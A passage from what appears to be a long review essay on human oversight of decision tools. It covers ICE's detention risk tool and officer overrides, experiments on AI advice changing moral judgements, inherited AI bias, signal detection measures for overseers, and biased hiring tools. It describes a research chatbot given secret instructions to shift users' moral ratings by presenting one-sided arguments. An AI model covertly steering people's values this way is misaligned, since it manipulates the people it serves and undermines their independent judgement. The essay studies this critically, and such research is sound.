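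Part of the rise in overrides may have come from a change in whom ICE arrested. The tool could recommend release for a low-risk person who already had a final deportation order, but ICE may have detained such people anyway because it expected to deport them soon. If ICE arrested more of them in early 2017, overrides would have risen without anyone becoming harsher.

Government Executive reported that the modified tool always recommended detention, but for low-risk people in New York it usually gave no recommendation. In 2018 it left 144 of 163 such cases to a supervisor. The office detained 158 of the 163 without bond, so it must have detained at least 139 of the 144. The tool had given these supervisors no recommendation to follow, so either they were applying a policy or they wanted to detain these people anyway.

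The office's staff had earlier been able and willing to override the tool's harsh recommendations. In 2013 the tool recommended detention for 95 people with low ratings, but the office detained only 66 without bond, so it overrode at least 29 of those recommendations.

In his declaration, Hausman attributes New York's fall in releases to changes in the tool's recommendations. He reports that releases without bond, across all risk levels, fell from 16 percent before 6 June 2017 to under 2 percent afterwards. But his yearly figures show that most of this fall came earlier, from 26 percent in 2014 to 6 percent in 2015, so the before-and-after comparison greatly overstates what happened in June 2017. Bond offers also fell when the tool stopped recommending them, from 559 in 2014 to 45 in 2015 and one in 2016, though officers could still legally offer bond. ICE adopted new enforcement priorities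 around the same time, so these figures cannot show how much the software contributed.

Immigration judges, who do not see the tool's results, released on bond about 40 percent of the people ICE had detained, according to the lawsuit (The Intercept, 2020). They heard cases weeks or months later, with evidence that ICE may not have had, and not every detainee could get a hearing. Still, the figure suggests that judges outside the agency considered many of the people ICE was detaining safe enough to release.

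### How officers' disagreements changed the tool

Officers had been pushing the tool towards detention for years. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) measured how often officers recorded disagreement with the tool in 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. In an early version, officers disagreed with 32.6 percent of low danger ratings and 17.8 percent of high ones. In the version ICE was using in 2016, they disagreed with 20.3 percent of low ratings and only 1.7 percent of high ones.

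Koulish and Calvo call this gap punitive bias and use a statistical model to remove the part that differences between cases can explain. The rest could still reflect beliefs about risk if officers think the tool misses signs of danger.

Officers' disagreement with the tool also shifted with the political climate, which is harder to explain by new information about detainees. On 26 September 2016 the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Officers had been disagreeing with about 26 percent of low danger ratings around that time, and the rate rose to 43.5 percent the next day and 53.1 percent the day after. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a regression in the same paper puts the usual rate at 7.4 percent and attributes only about 5 percentage points to the endorsement. The surge was also brief, but the scoring had not changed, and the endorsement gave officers no information about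 whether a particular detainee would flee.

ICE treated such disagreements as faults in the tool. In a January 2014 memo, it told field offices that new scoring would bring recommendations closer to the decisions officers were already making. ICE expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override" the tool. Koulish and Evans describe this as the tail wagging the dog. The agency judged the tool partly by its override rate, which gave the designers a reason to copy the officers' preferences whether or not those preferences reflected risk.

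The 2014 revision made the tool more lenient in some ways. It lowered the scores for several property and immigration offences and began recommending release for people with a low danger rating and a medium flight rating. But it also made a low danger rating harder to get, and two traffic offences within five years were now enough to rule one out. The share of people rated a low danger fell from nearly 40 percent in the tool's first period to 19 percent by 2015–16, partly because ICE was also arresting different people.

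This history complicates any study that measures influence by how often people agree with a tool. Overrides can become rarer because overseers' decisions have shifted towards the tool's recommendations, or because designers have changed the tool to match what overseers decide, as certainly happened at ICE.

### Absorption, obedience or agreement

New York's officers became harsher before June 2017, and releases across the country dropped as soon as the tool changed. If officers had absorbed the tool's new priority, they should instead have become harsher after June 2017, probably gradually. Officers also detained nearly everyone for whom the tool made no recommendation. Absorption could explain this, since officers who had adopted the tool's priority would apply it to those cases too, but a strict policy would have the same effect.

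An older episode looks more like officers absorbing the tool's values. In the year after the 2012 election, their overall rate of disagreement with the tool fell from 30 percent to a little over 15 percent, although the scoring stayed the same. Koulish and Calvo think officers may have been adjusting to a tool more lenient than they were. Officers may also have grown tired of writing explanations. Disagreement later rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached, again with no change in the scoring, so any earlier change in officers' views was probably not deep.

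Obedience explains more of the evidence, including the sudden drop in releases, the supervisors who overruled officers and the detention of low-risk people without any recommendation from the tool. Hausman suggests that officers' lack of independence may be why they so rarely overrode recommendations to detain. Fear of blame for a harmful release would also discourage such overrides. But obedience alone doesn't easily explain why releases halved in June, months after the president's order and the secretary's memos took effect.

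The software may have added pressure by changing which decisions officers had to explain. Until June, they had to write down why they wanted to detain someone against a recommendation to release. Afterwards, they had to write down why they wanted to release someone against a recommendation to detain. Small burdens like this can affect what officers do. Hausman cites research by Mummolo showing that New York City police made fewer street stops after their department required more paperwork for each one.

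The remaining possibility is that ICE changed the tool to match what its officers already wanted. This fits the 2014 memo and the surge in overrides before June 2017. But it cannot fully explain the change, because officers who wanted to detain nearly everyone could already do so by overriding the tool. The sudden drop in releases means the old version had still led to some, and after the change some officers kept ordering releases until supervisors stopped them. The evidence best fits an agency that was becoming harsher for its own reasons and used the software to make the remaining lenient decisions harsher too.

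ICE wrote the policy, owned the tool and employed the people who were supposed to check it, so researchers cannot fully separate the tool's influence from the agency's using ICE's records. An experiment could separate them by sending the same policy memo to every office and changing the software, but not the scores, in only half of them. If releases fell further in the offices with the new software, the tool would have caused the difference.

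To show that officers' values had changed, researchers would need confidential risk estimates from them, as with Kentucky's judges, and would need to see what they did if ICE restored the release recommendation in some offices. If officers still detained people whom they privately rated as safe and would once have chosen to release, that would be much better evidence of absorption than anything in the existing records. This test may still be possible, because *Automating Deportation* (2024), a report by the immigrant advocacy group Mijente, lists the tool as still in use.

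## Whether people's moral judgements change or only their answers

ICE's records contain what officers decided, but not what they privately thought was right. An officer can detain someone on a tool's advice and still believe it was a mistake. A change in an officer's judgement counts as absorption only if the officer would give the same answer with no supervisor reading the form, and would keep giving it after the tool is gone.

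Psychologists have tested both conditions, mostly with chatbots that advise on moral dilemmas. The participants were students and members of the public, who had no duty to check anything and harmed nobody if they chose badly. These experiments can show that an AI can change a moral judgement, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens to people who review cases for a living.

### Answers given aloud and on paper

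In psychologist Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiment, a participant answers questions after a group of actors who all give the same wrong answer. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted this design to moral dilemmas, replacing the group with an AI for some participants. The 165 participants judged eighteen cases, such as whether a man should push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway railcar from killing five people.

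Four groups of about 41 people responded to moral dilemmas. One group answered alone. People in another joined a video call with six actors and answered after four of them. A third group heard what they believed was an AI give its verdict, and a fourth heard the verdict with a sentence or two of reasoning, for example that one option would save more lives. The "AI" was a researcher playing recordings of a robotic voice. On twelve of the dilemmas, the actors and the AI gave answers that most people would reject.

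The researchers measured how far each person's answers were from a set of "predicted" answers, taking a smaller distance to mean more conformity. The average distance was 1.12 for people who had heard the group, 1.23 for those who had heard the AI with reasons and 1.56 for those who had heard only its verdicts. By this measure, giving reasons made the AI about as influential as six people who all agreed.

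Participants answered aloud and then filled in their own form. In the group condition, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, so people often said things they did not believe. The figure was 2.6 percent for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 percent for the AI that did not. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the group produced only outward agreement, while the AI that gave reasons led people to revise their moral judgements.

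The conclusion about the group is much safer than the one about the AI. People had an obvious motive to agree with six others on a call, and several said in interviews that they had felt pressure or feared being judged. With the AI, they had nobody to please, so they had little reason to say one thing and write another. Someone who privately disagreed but trusted the AI's answer over their own would have written down the AI's answer too. One participant said the AI knew more about morality than they did, and another said it would have been harder to choose without it, which are both consistent with deference. People also wrote their answers straight after giving the spoken ones, so they may have wanted to be consistent.

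People who ignored the AI would also show a small gap between speech and writing. The gap was smallest for the AI that gave no reasons, which participants tended to dismiss as badly trained. Matching answers are evidence of a private change only if the AI influenced them, and the paper is confusing on this point. It describes the "predicted" answers as coming from the people who answered alone. If so, a small distance from them would mean that someone had kept their own judgement, the reverse of what the researchers report. Their reading makes sense only if "predicted" refers to the scripted answers.

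The paper is also inconsistent about which way the script leaned. The methods section describes the scripted answers as deontological (judging actions by duties and rules), but according to the discussion, the AI made people more utilitarian (more willing to harm one person to save several). With so few people in each group, the data also cannot rule out that the human group was much more influential than the reasoning AI.

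Still, the 56 percent figure is a reason for caution about the field evidence from courts and detention offices. A judge's bail order and an officer's recorded disagreement are both public answers, which colleagues and superiors can read. If more than half of people's answers can change between a video call and a private form, recorded agreement with a tool is weak evidence of what the overseer believes.

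### ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the "switch" version, people are asked whether it is right to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the "bridge" version, whether it is right to push a stranger into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the stranger.

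For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of its answers before asking for their own judgement. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

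The advice seemed to have a large effect. In the bridge version, 63 percent of people whom ChatGPT had advised to make the sacrifice thought pushing the stranger was right, compared with 25 percent of those it had advised against it. With the same text attributed to a moral adviser, the figures were 72 and 17 percent.

Krügel and colleagues also asked people whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80 percent said yes. But the answers people thought they would have given still differed according to the advice they had read. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so these answers should have been about the same in both groups if people could discount its influence. They conclude that people had adopted ChatGPT's random position as their own. This goes further than the effect Green and Chen suspected in people who saw risk scores, because these participants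 seem to have believed they had held the view all along.

However, both findings depend on which participants the researchers counted. At the end, they asked people to identify who had advised them and what the advice was, and they analysed only the 767 people (41 percent) who got both right. They had planned this in advance because it is hard to test the effect of advice on people who did not take it in. But people who have forgotten the advice may guess that it matched their own opinion. Those who already agreed with it would then be more likely to be counted, which could make the advice seem influential even if it had no effect.

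Suppose that 40 percent of people think pushing is right regardless of the advice they get, and that half of all people forget the advice and guess that it matched their own view. Of 100 people advised to push, the 50 who remember the advice pass the check, and 20 of them think pushing is right. Of the 50 who forget, only the 20 who think pushing is right guess correctly. So 40 of the 70 people who pass, or 57 percent, think pushing is right. Of 100 people advised not to push, the 50 who remember pass, along with the 30 who forget and think pushing is wrong. Only 20 of these 80, or 25 percent, think pushing is right. The advice has changed nobody's mind, and people who say they would have judged the same way without it are correct, yet the gap between the two groups is nearly as large as the one in the experiment.

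Nobody knows whether participants guessed like this. But *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), the researchers' own replication, used the same check and counted the 1,269 people who passed it. By then ChatGPT avoided taking sides on the trolley problem, so the researchers reused two of its 2022 answers. They tested only the bridge version and showed half of the participants the verdict without the argument.

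| Source of the advice | Think pushing is right, advised to push | Think pushing is right, advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, verdict only | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% |

The arguments made no detectable difference, although people rated advice as more plausible when it came with one. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people in a painful dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of the choice, and only afterwards persuade themselves that the advice was sound.

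The Japanese study *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) provides a check, because its analysis included people who had forgotten the advice. In a comparison group of 111 people who received no advice, 50.5 percent approved of the sacrifice in the switch version and 22.5 percent in the bridge version. Advice from ChatGPT or a supposed expert moved answers in both directions in the switch version, but had no detectable effect in the bridge version, where Krügel and colleagues had found large shifts.

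Ikeda suggests that a logical argument does little against strong feelings about pushing someone to his death, perhaps especially in Japan. The memory check could also explain part of the difference. Ikeda's comparison is imperfect because the people without advice came from a separate survey a few weeks earlier, but the switch result is still good evidence that a chatbot's advice can influence moral judgements on which people are evenly split. An overseer with a settled view about jailing people for minor offences may respond to advice more like Ikeda's participants did in the bridge case.

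Advice can influence how people behave when money is at stake, as well as how they answer hypothetical trolley problems. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people lied more for financial gain after reading AI advice that encouraged dishonesty. They may have cared about honesty as much as before and used the advice as an excuse. In the 2025 experiment, other participants could pay to punish people who had acted selfishly. They punished selfishness less if the person had been advised to be selfish, and more if the person had gone against advice to be generous, whether the advice came from an AI or a human. People who expect to be judged this way have a reason to follow advice even if their values stay the same.

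### Moral ratings two weeks later

None of these trolley experiments included a follow-up after the session. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) included one in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a study of 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral eight fairly minor wrongs were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). After each rating, they spent five minutes with a chatbot and then rated the same wrong again.

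For four of the wrongs, the chatbot discussed the case with secret instructions to change the participant's rating. If the rating was above 5, it raised mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance to undo the harm. If the rating was below 5, it raised aggravating factors, such as harm that the wrongdoer should have foreseen. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Fourteen to sixteen days later, 47 people rated the eight wrongs again.

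| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the changes lasted two weeks and grew stronger. But the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way by themselves. A person who happens to give an unusually harsh rating one day will probably give a milder one the next time. In the neutral row, harsh ratings that become milder and mild ones that become harsher largely cancel out, so the average looks more stable than the individual ratings are.

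The researchers checked for this by separating the neutral cases that people had first rated above 5 from those they had rated below it. Ratings in neither group changed during the five-minute chat, so the persuasive chatbot's immediate effect appears to be real. Over the next two weeks, though, the neutral ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly, while ratings of the cases where the chatbot had argued for leniency stayed about the same, so the difference between them shrank. The comparison for cases where the chatbot had argued for strictness included too few people to be conclusive. Some of the chatbot's influence may well have lasted two weeks, but it is unclear how much.

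Participants also said how severely the wrongdoer should be punished, which is closer to what an overseer decides. These answers changed much less. They shifted slightly just after the conversations, and overall that shift was gone two weeks later, although people whom the chatbot had made stricter did want more punishment by then. Teng and colleagues point out that they had told the chatbot to change views on immorality, not on punishment. But a person who had really come to take nepotism less seriously would probably want a milder penalty for it.

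The follow-up used the same eight wrongs, so the experiment also could not show whether people had changed a general value or only their opinion of one manager. To test for a changed value, the researchers would have needed to ask about new cases, such as a head teacher who hires her nephew.

### Mistakes that people keep after the tool is gone

The clearest evidence that an AI tool can still influence people after they stop using it comes from tasks that have little to do with morality. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. For half of the participants, more dark cells than light meant the patient was ill, and the other half had the opposite rule. A supposed AI labelled each picture. Its labels were always wrong when the cells were split 40 to 60, close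 to the dividing line, and right otherwise.

In one experiment, 100 people judged 60 pictures with an AI's labels and then 25 without them, while 99 others worked alone. On pictures with a 40–60 split of dark and light cells, people with the AI's labels made errors 35 percent of the time, against 6 percent for people working alone. Once the first group no longer had the labels, the error rates were 18 and 5 percent. People who had used the AI also put 58 percent of new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the category that the AI had wrongly favoured, compared with 43 percent for the others.

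In a further experiment, the effect was even more persistent. The error rate was 37 percent with the AI and 33 percent after it was removed. Practising alone first did not help, as the error rate for people who did so rose from 7 percent alone to 37 percent with the AI. About four in five participants said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

This resembles a change in a decision threshold. The correct threshold was 50 percent dark cells, but for people with the first rule, the AI in effect used one between 30 and 40 percent. Some of them kept using the lower threshold when they worked without the AI. Similarly, a judge who has spent a year with a tool that recommends detention above a 25 percent risk might come to see 25 percent as the natural threshold.

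But where to draw the line in this experiment was a question of fact. Participants did not have to weigh a missed illness against a false alarm, and nobody would suffer from either mistake. They may have thought that the AI could see something in the pictures that they had missed, in which case they had learned something false from a source they trusted. The test without the AI also came in the same session, so it is not evidence of a change that lasts for weeks.

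A second set of experiments suggests that trust was partly responsible. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, some participants first read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. After the AI was switched off, they misjudged the pictures it had got wrong about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent for people who read no warning. If the errors had come only from habit, a general warning about AI should not have made so much difference. The warning did not measurably reduce people's tendency to favour the AI's answer on evenly split pictures, where looking harder could not reveal a right answer, as may often be the case with moral questions.

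Vicente and Matute also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians' decisions changed after they had repeatedly seen an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out what the model relied on. This is a rare example involving professionals, but the clinicians may have learned a better way to predict without changing what they valued.

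### Judgements made before the AI answers

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, recorded what people thought before they saw the AI's answer. Participants looked at sets of twelve faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Half of the sets were more sad, but a first group of 50 people called 53 percent of all the sets sad. An image-recognition model trained on these answers called 65 percent sad. The human answers were noisy, and the model predicted them better by exaggerating their slight bias towards "sad".

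A new group then judged 300 sets. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the model's and could change their mind. When the model disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, their first answers also moved towards "sad". They called 49.9 percent of the sets sad before working with the AI, 50.7 percent in the first block of trials with it and 61.4 percent in the last. People who saw other humans' answers instead of the model's showed no such increase, partly because those answers were less biased.

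The absorption view predicts this slow drift, which differs from the sudden jump in Kentucky when judges first received the state's recommendation. People answered before seeing the AI's verdict on each set, so they could not have been copying it, but they could have been anticipating it because the AI was still about to reply. As with the tissue pictures, they may also have concluded that the AI was better at the task. Glickman and Sharot say that if people see an AI as superior, learning from it can be perfectly rational, even when it is biased. They also found that people's judgements improved when the AI was accurate.

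So people can carry a machine's way of classifying things into their own judgements. It is still a guess that they would do the same with values, because few people care much whether twelve faces look sad, while most judges have firm opinions about crime and liberty.

### Hidden influence on political opinions

Political opinions are closer to an overseer's values than judgements about tissue samples are. Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, in which slanted AI writing assistants changed users' opinions even when the users had been told about the slant. A writing assistant can influence users without arguing for a view, since they may accept a suggested phrase just to finish a sentence. Similarly, a caseworker who lets an AI draft the reasons for a decision might come to believe those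 reasons after signing them.

The warning's failure contrasts with the tissue experiments. Someone who distrusts a diagnosis can recount the cells, but someone who distrusts a sentence about a social issue has no similar way to check whether it has affected them.

Overseers with firm opinions may be harder to influence in this way. But a new officer who learns the job with a tool may have no settled idea of how much risk is too much, and may be as easy to influence as the people who judged the faces.

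### Being persuaded and absorbing a value unnoticed

Suppose an AI tells a bail judge that people often lose their jobs after a few days in jail. The judge, who had not thought much about this, checks that it is true and from then on gives liberty more weight. Another judge spends a year looking at risk scores labelled "high", and a 35 percent risk that once seemed acceptable now looks alarming. Both judges have changed how they weigh jailing someone needlessly against releasing someone they should have held, and the change may last after they stop using the tool.

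The judge who learned about lost jobs was persuaded. She can say what changed her mind, so a colleague can challenge her reason or show that her facts are wrong. She might well have become a better judge. The judge who got used to the labels absorbed a value without noticing. He could not explain the change if asked, so he has no reason that a colleague could challenge. He might still reject the change if someone showed him his decisions from a year ago.

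By this standard, the trolley experiments are poor examples of persuasion. ChatGPT gave opposite advice on the same question, and removing its arguments did not make the advice less influential. If Krügel and colleagues are right that people wanted relief from a hard choice, most of them were probably deferring, even if they later thought the answer was their own. Reasons did seem to matter to Venerina and colleagues' participants, perhaps because most people reject the scripted verdicts, and it is easy to blame a strange verdict on a faulty machine when no reason is given.

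The Hong Kong conversations are harder to classify. Participants discussed each wrong openly and heard considerations that a sensible person might accept, so in one sense the chatbot persuaded them. But it chose those considerations to oppose whatever rating they had just given, which made the selection unfair even if each point was fair. The same person could hear only excuses for one wrongdoer and only accusations against another, and become more lenient about the first and stricter about the second.

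Teng and colleagues say that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. They infer this from participants finding the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But they did not report asking participants whether they had noticed the attempt, and people can find two speakers equally convincing while knowing that one of them is arguing for something. The chatbot concealed only its aim, since participants could read its arguments on the screen.

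An AI that explains its recommendations to an overseer could be just as selective as the Hong Kong chatbot. Its influence would be easier to trace than slow drift, because an agency could read the explanations and look for what they leave out. The overseer would find the omissions harder to spot. An officer who has heard ten good reasons to detain people and none to release them can defend every detention sincerely and with good arguments.

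## Whether overseers notice faulty values as readily as faulty facts

Suppose a tool rates a family as high risk because it lists an assault conviction for the father. If the conviction belongs to another man with the same name, a child welfare worker can find this out from the court record. Now suppose the conviction is his and the tool correctly puts the risk to the children at 20 percent, but its designers made it recommend an investigation for every family above 15 percent. A worker who thinks this threshold is too low will find nothing in the file to prove it.

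Outcomes don't help much either. At a true risk of 20 percent, four out of five families will turn out to be fine, as the designers knew when they chose the threshold. The worker can only judge the threshold against an outside standard, such as the law, the agency's policy or their own sense of what is right. If years of working with the tool have shifted that sense, the fault becomes harder to see the longer it lasts.

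Factual mistakes can be hard to catch too. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers, describes a tool that diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly and doctors who manage 80 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, the tool is right and the doctor wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 percent of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 percent. A doctor who overrode the tool at every disagreement would introduce more errors than they corrected. A further test or the course of the illness may eventually show who was right about a diagnosis, but not how much risk a patient should have to accept.

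### Seeing a fault and being ready to object

An overseer who never objects may be unable to see a tool's faults, or may see them and let them pass. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it applies whenever people have to judge something from noisy evidence, such as whether a defendant is guilty.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study people who check AI. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well an overseer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, from response bias, which is how readily the overseer reports a fault, given the evidence they perceive.

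Researchers usually calculate both from two figures. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer objects to, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that the overseer objects to. The function z turns each share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

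A d′ of 0 means the overseer can't tell good outputs from bad. A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to object, and a negative c means the overseer is eager to.

Suppose two overseers each review 100 faulty outputs and 100 sound ones. One objects to 84 of the faulty outputs and 50 of the sound ones. The other objects to 50 of the faulty outputs and 16 of the sound ones. Both make 134 correct calls out of 200, and both have a d′ of about 1. But c is about −0.5 for the first overseer and 0.5 for the second, who misses more than three times as many faults. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI decision support in general can miss a shift in how much evidence people demand if they record only people's accuracy or their agreement with the tool.

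Someone has to decide which outputs are faulty before anyone can count how many an overseer catches. This is fairly simple for a wrong diagnosis, but Langer and colleagues point out that for unfairness it requires choosing a standard of fairness. An overseer who has absorbed a tool's priorities could have perfect sensitivity by their own standard and still let the tool's faulty values through.

The standard may even come from the company that built the tool. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many that companies use in hiring. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, imagine a provider whose technical documents define fairness as certain minimum selection rates for minority groups. They ask whether that definition would bind an overseer at the company using the system. If it did, the overseer could report that the tool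 had stopped meeting the definition, but not that the definition was wrong.

Overseers also face a practical obstacle to noticing faulty values. Gaube and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish between whether signs of a problem are available to overseers and whether overseers can detect them. A wrong fact usually leaves a sign in the case it affects, but a wrong priority may show only in a pattern across hundreds of cases, which an overseer reviewing one file at a time never sees.

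### Child welfare workers and a software fault

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. The workers who take the calls decide whether to "screen in" a report, which sends a social worker to visit the family. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns hundreds of administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child scored 18 or more for the risk of later removal from home, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

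A software fault then caused some database queries to return zeros in place of real information about a family, so the workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county had to investigate by law.

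The workers screened in 66 percent of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at catching understated risks. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They screened in 71 percent of the cases that deserved the mandatory mark, and the rate was about the same whatever score they saw.

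If every departure from the tool counts as an objection, these figures give a rough estimate of sensitivity. The workers dropped 43 percent of the wrongly marked cases and presumably about 29 percent of the rightly marked ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.4. Among the cases with scores of 11 to 15, they screened in 60 percent of the understated ones and 30 percent of the others, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. Neither value is high, but many of the errors were small, and a score of 18 that should have been 17 is hardly worth catching. The workers also had reasons to drop a correctly scored case, such as what the caller had told them.

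The workers changed how they screened cases when the tool arrived in August 2016. Before then, they screened in 58 percent of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory mark, compared with 71 percent afterwards. They seem to have used the score but departed from it when other information contradicted it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues judge the workers against the corrected score, which is itself only a forecast. Visits to the families provide a partial check. Among screened-in cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county later provided services in more than half of those with understated scores and in 15 percent of the others. So the extra cases the workers picked out were mostly ones their colleagues also thought serious.

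De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that the workers did well partly because they could still look at the original records, which were correct even when the score wasn't. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Whether people who started the job with the tool would do as well is an open question. The workers corrected individual cases but don't appear to have realised that the software was broken.

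The same workers might not have noticed a bad threshold. If the software had worked perfectly but the county had set the mandatory line at 15 instead of 18, every score would still have matched its file. The workers might have felt that they were sending social workers to too many homes, but they had no obvious figure to compare this with. They screened in around 45 percent of cases both before and after the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the agency investigating as many families as it could afford. If so, the working threshold came largely from the budget, and years of experience with it would have taught the workers more about what the agency could afford than about where the threshold should be.

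Values can also influence which factual errors people correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts in which some sentencing recommendations were wrong because of human error. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too lenient for violent offences. Judges may be equally able to spot both kinds of mistake but more willing to object to one of them.

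### Professionals who knew that the tool discriminated

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment that removed the difficulty of noticing faulty values. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

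The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding numbers and played a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or returned more money. One group of 460 professionals chose without a tool, another 474 had a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" tool that used both. The generic tool strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

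Gaudeul and colleagues told participants that relying on the generic tool might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how many plus or minus signs the tool gave each applicant for being male, female, German or Italian, so participants did not have to work out the tool's priorities from its recommendations.

Even so, participants were as likely to follow the generic tool as the fair one. Without a tool, they had favoured women on average. This preference disappeared with the fair tool, and with the generic tool they favoured men. The generic tool also led them to discriminate against Italians.

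Neither tool strongly influenced the participants. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better than the other's, participants chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion instead of automation bias. But even this weak influence reversed the direction of gender discrimination, so an overseer can disagree with a tool often and still pass on its bias.

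The preferences participants stated before choosing affected their choices about equally in all three groups. This suggests that the tool influenced choices in addition to people's existing preferences, without replacing them. Gaudeul and colleagues asked about preferences only at the start, so the study can't show whether those preferences changed.

Money complicates the result. The generic tool predicted performance better, with about 91 percent accuracy in the hiring task against 84.5 percent for the fair one, although the researchers tested both tools on the same applicants they had used to build them. Following either tool would have earned most participants more than their own choices did. Those who followed the generic tool may have thought discrimination was wrong but deferred to the tool for the money, or they may not have minded the discrimination at all. In a sense, this makes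 the experiment realistic, since a company that uses a discriminatory tool often has a commercial reason.

Interviews with 13 participants support the first reading. They distinguished between their own biases and their employer's, saw themselves as representing the employer, and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a tool. This resembles the obedience of immigration officers more than a loss of moral sensitivity, since people can recognise a faulty value and still not think it is their job to correct it.

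### Hiring advice with a hidden racial bias

The participants in Wilson, Sim and colleagues' study *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) had no such warning. Researchers from the University of Washington and Indiana University asked 528 Americans to screen résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Participants believed the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled people's choices and saved time.

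For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had matched these four for quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified. An attentive participant therefore had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

Participants did this first without a tool, then three more times, in random order, with advice that was balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked such résumés, and also tested the same bias in reverse. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often the tool and the participants favoured white candidates.

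| Advice | Tool, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | Tool, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
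| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

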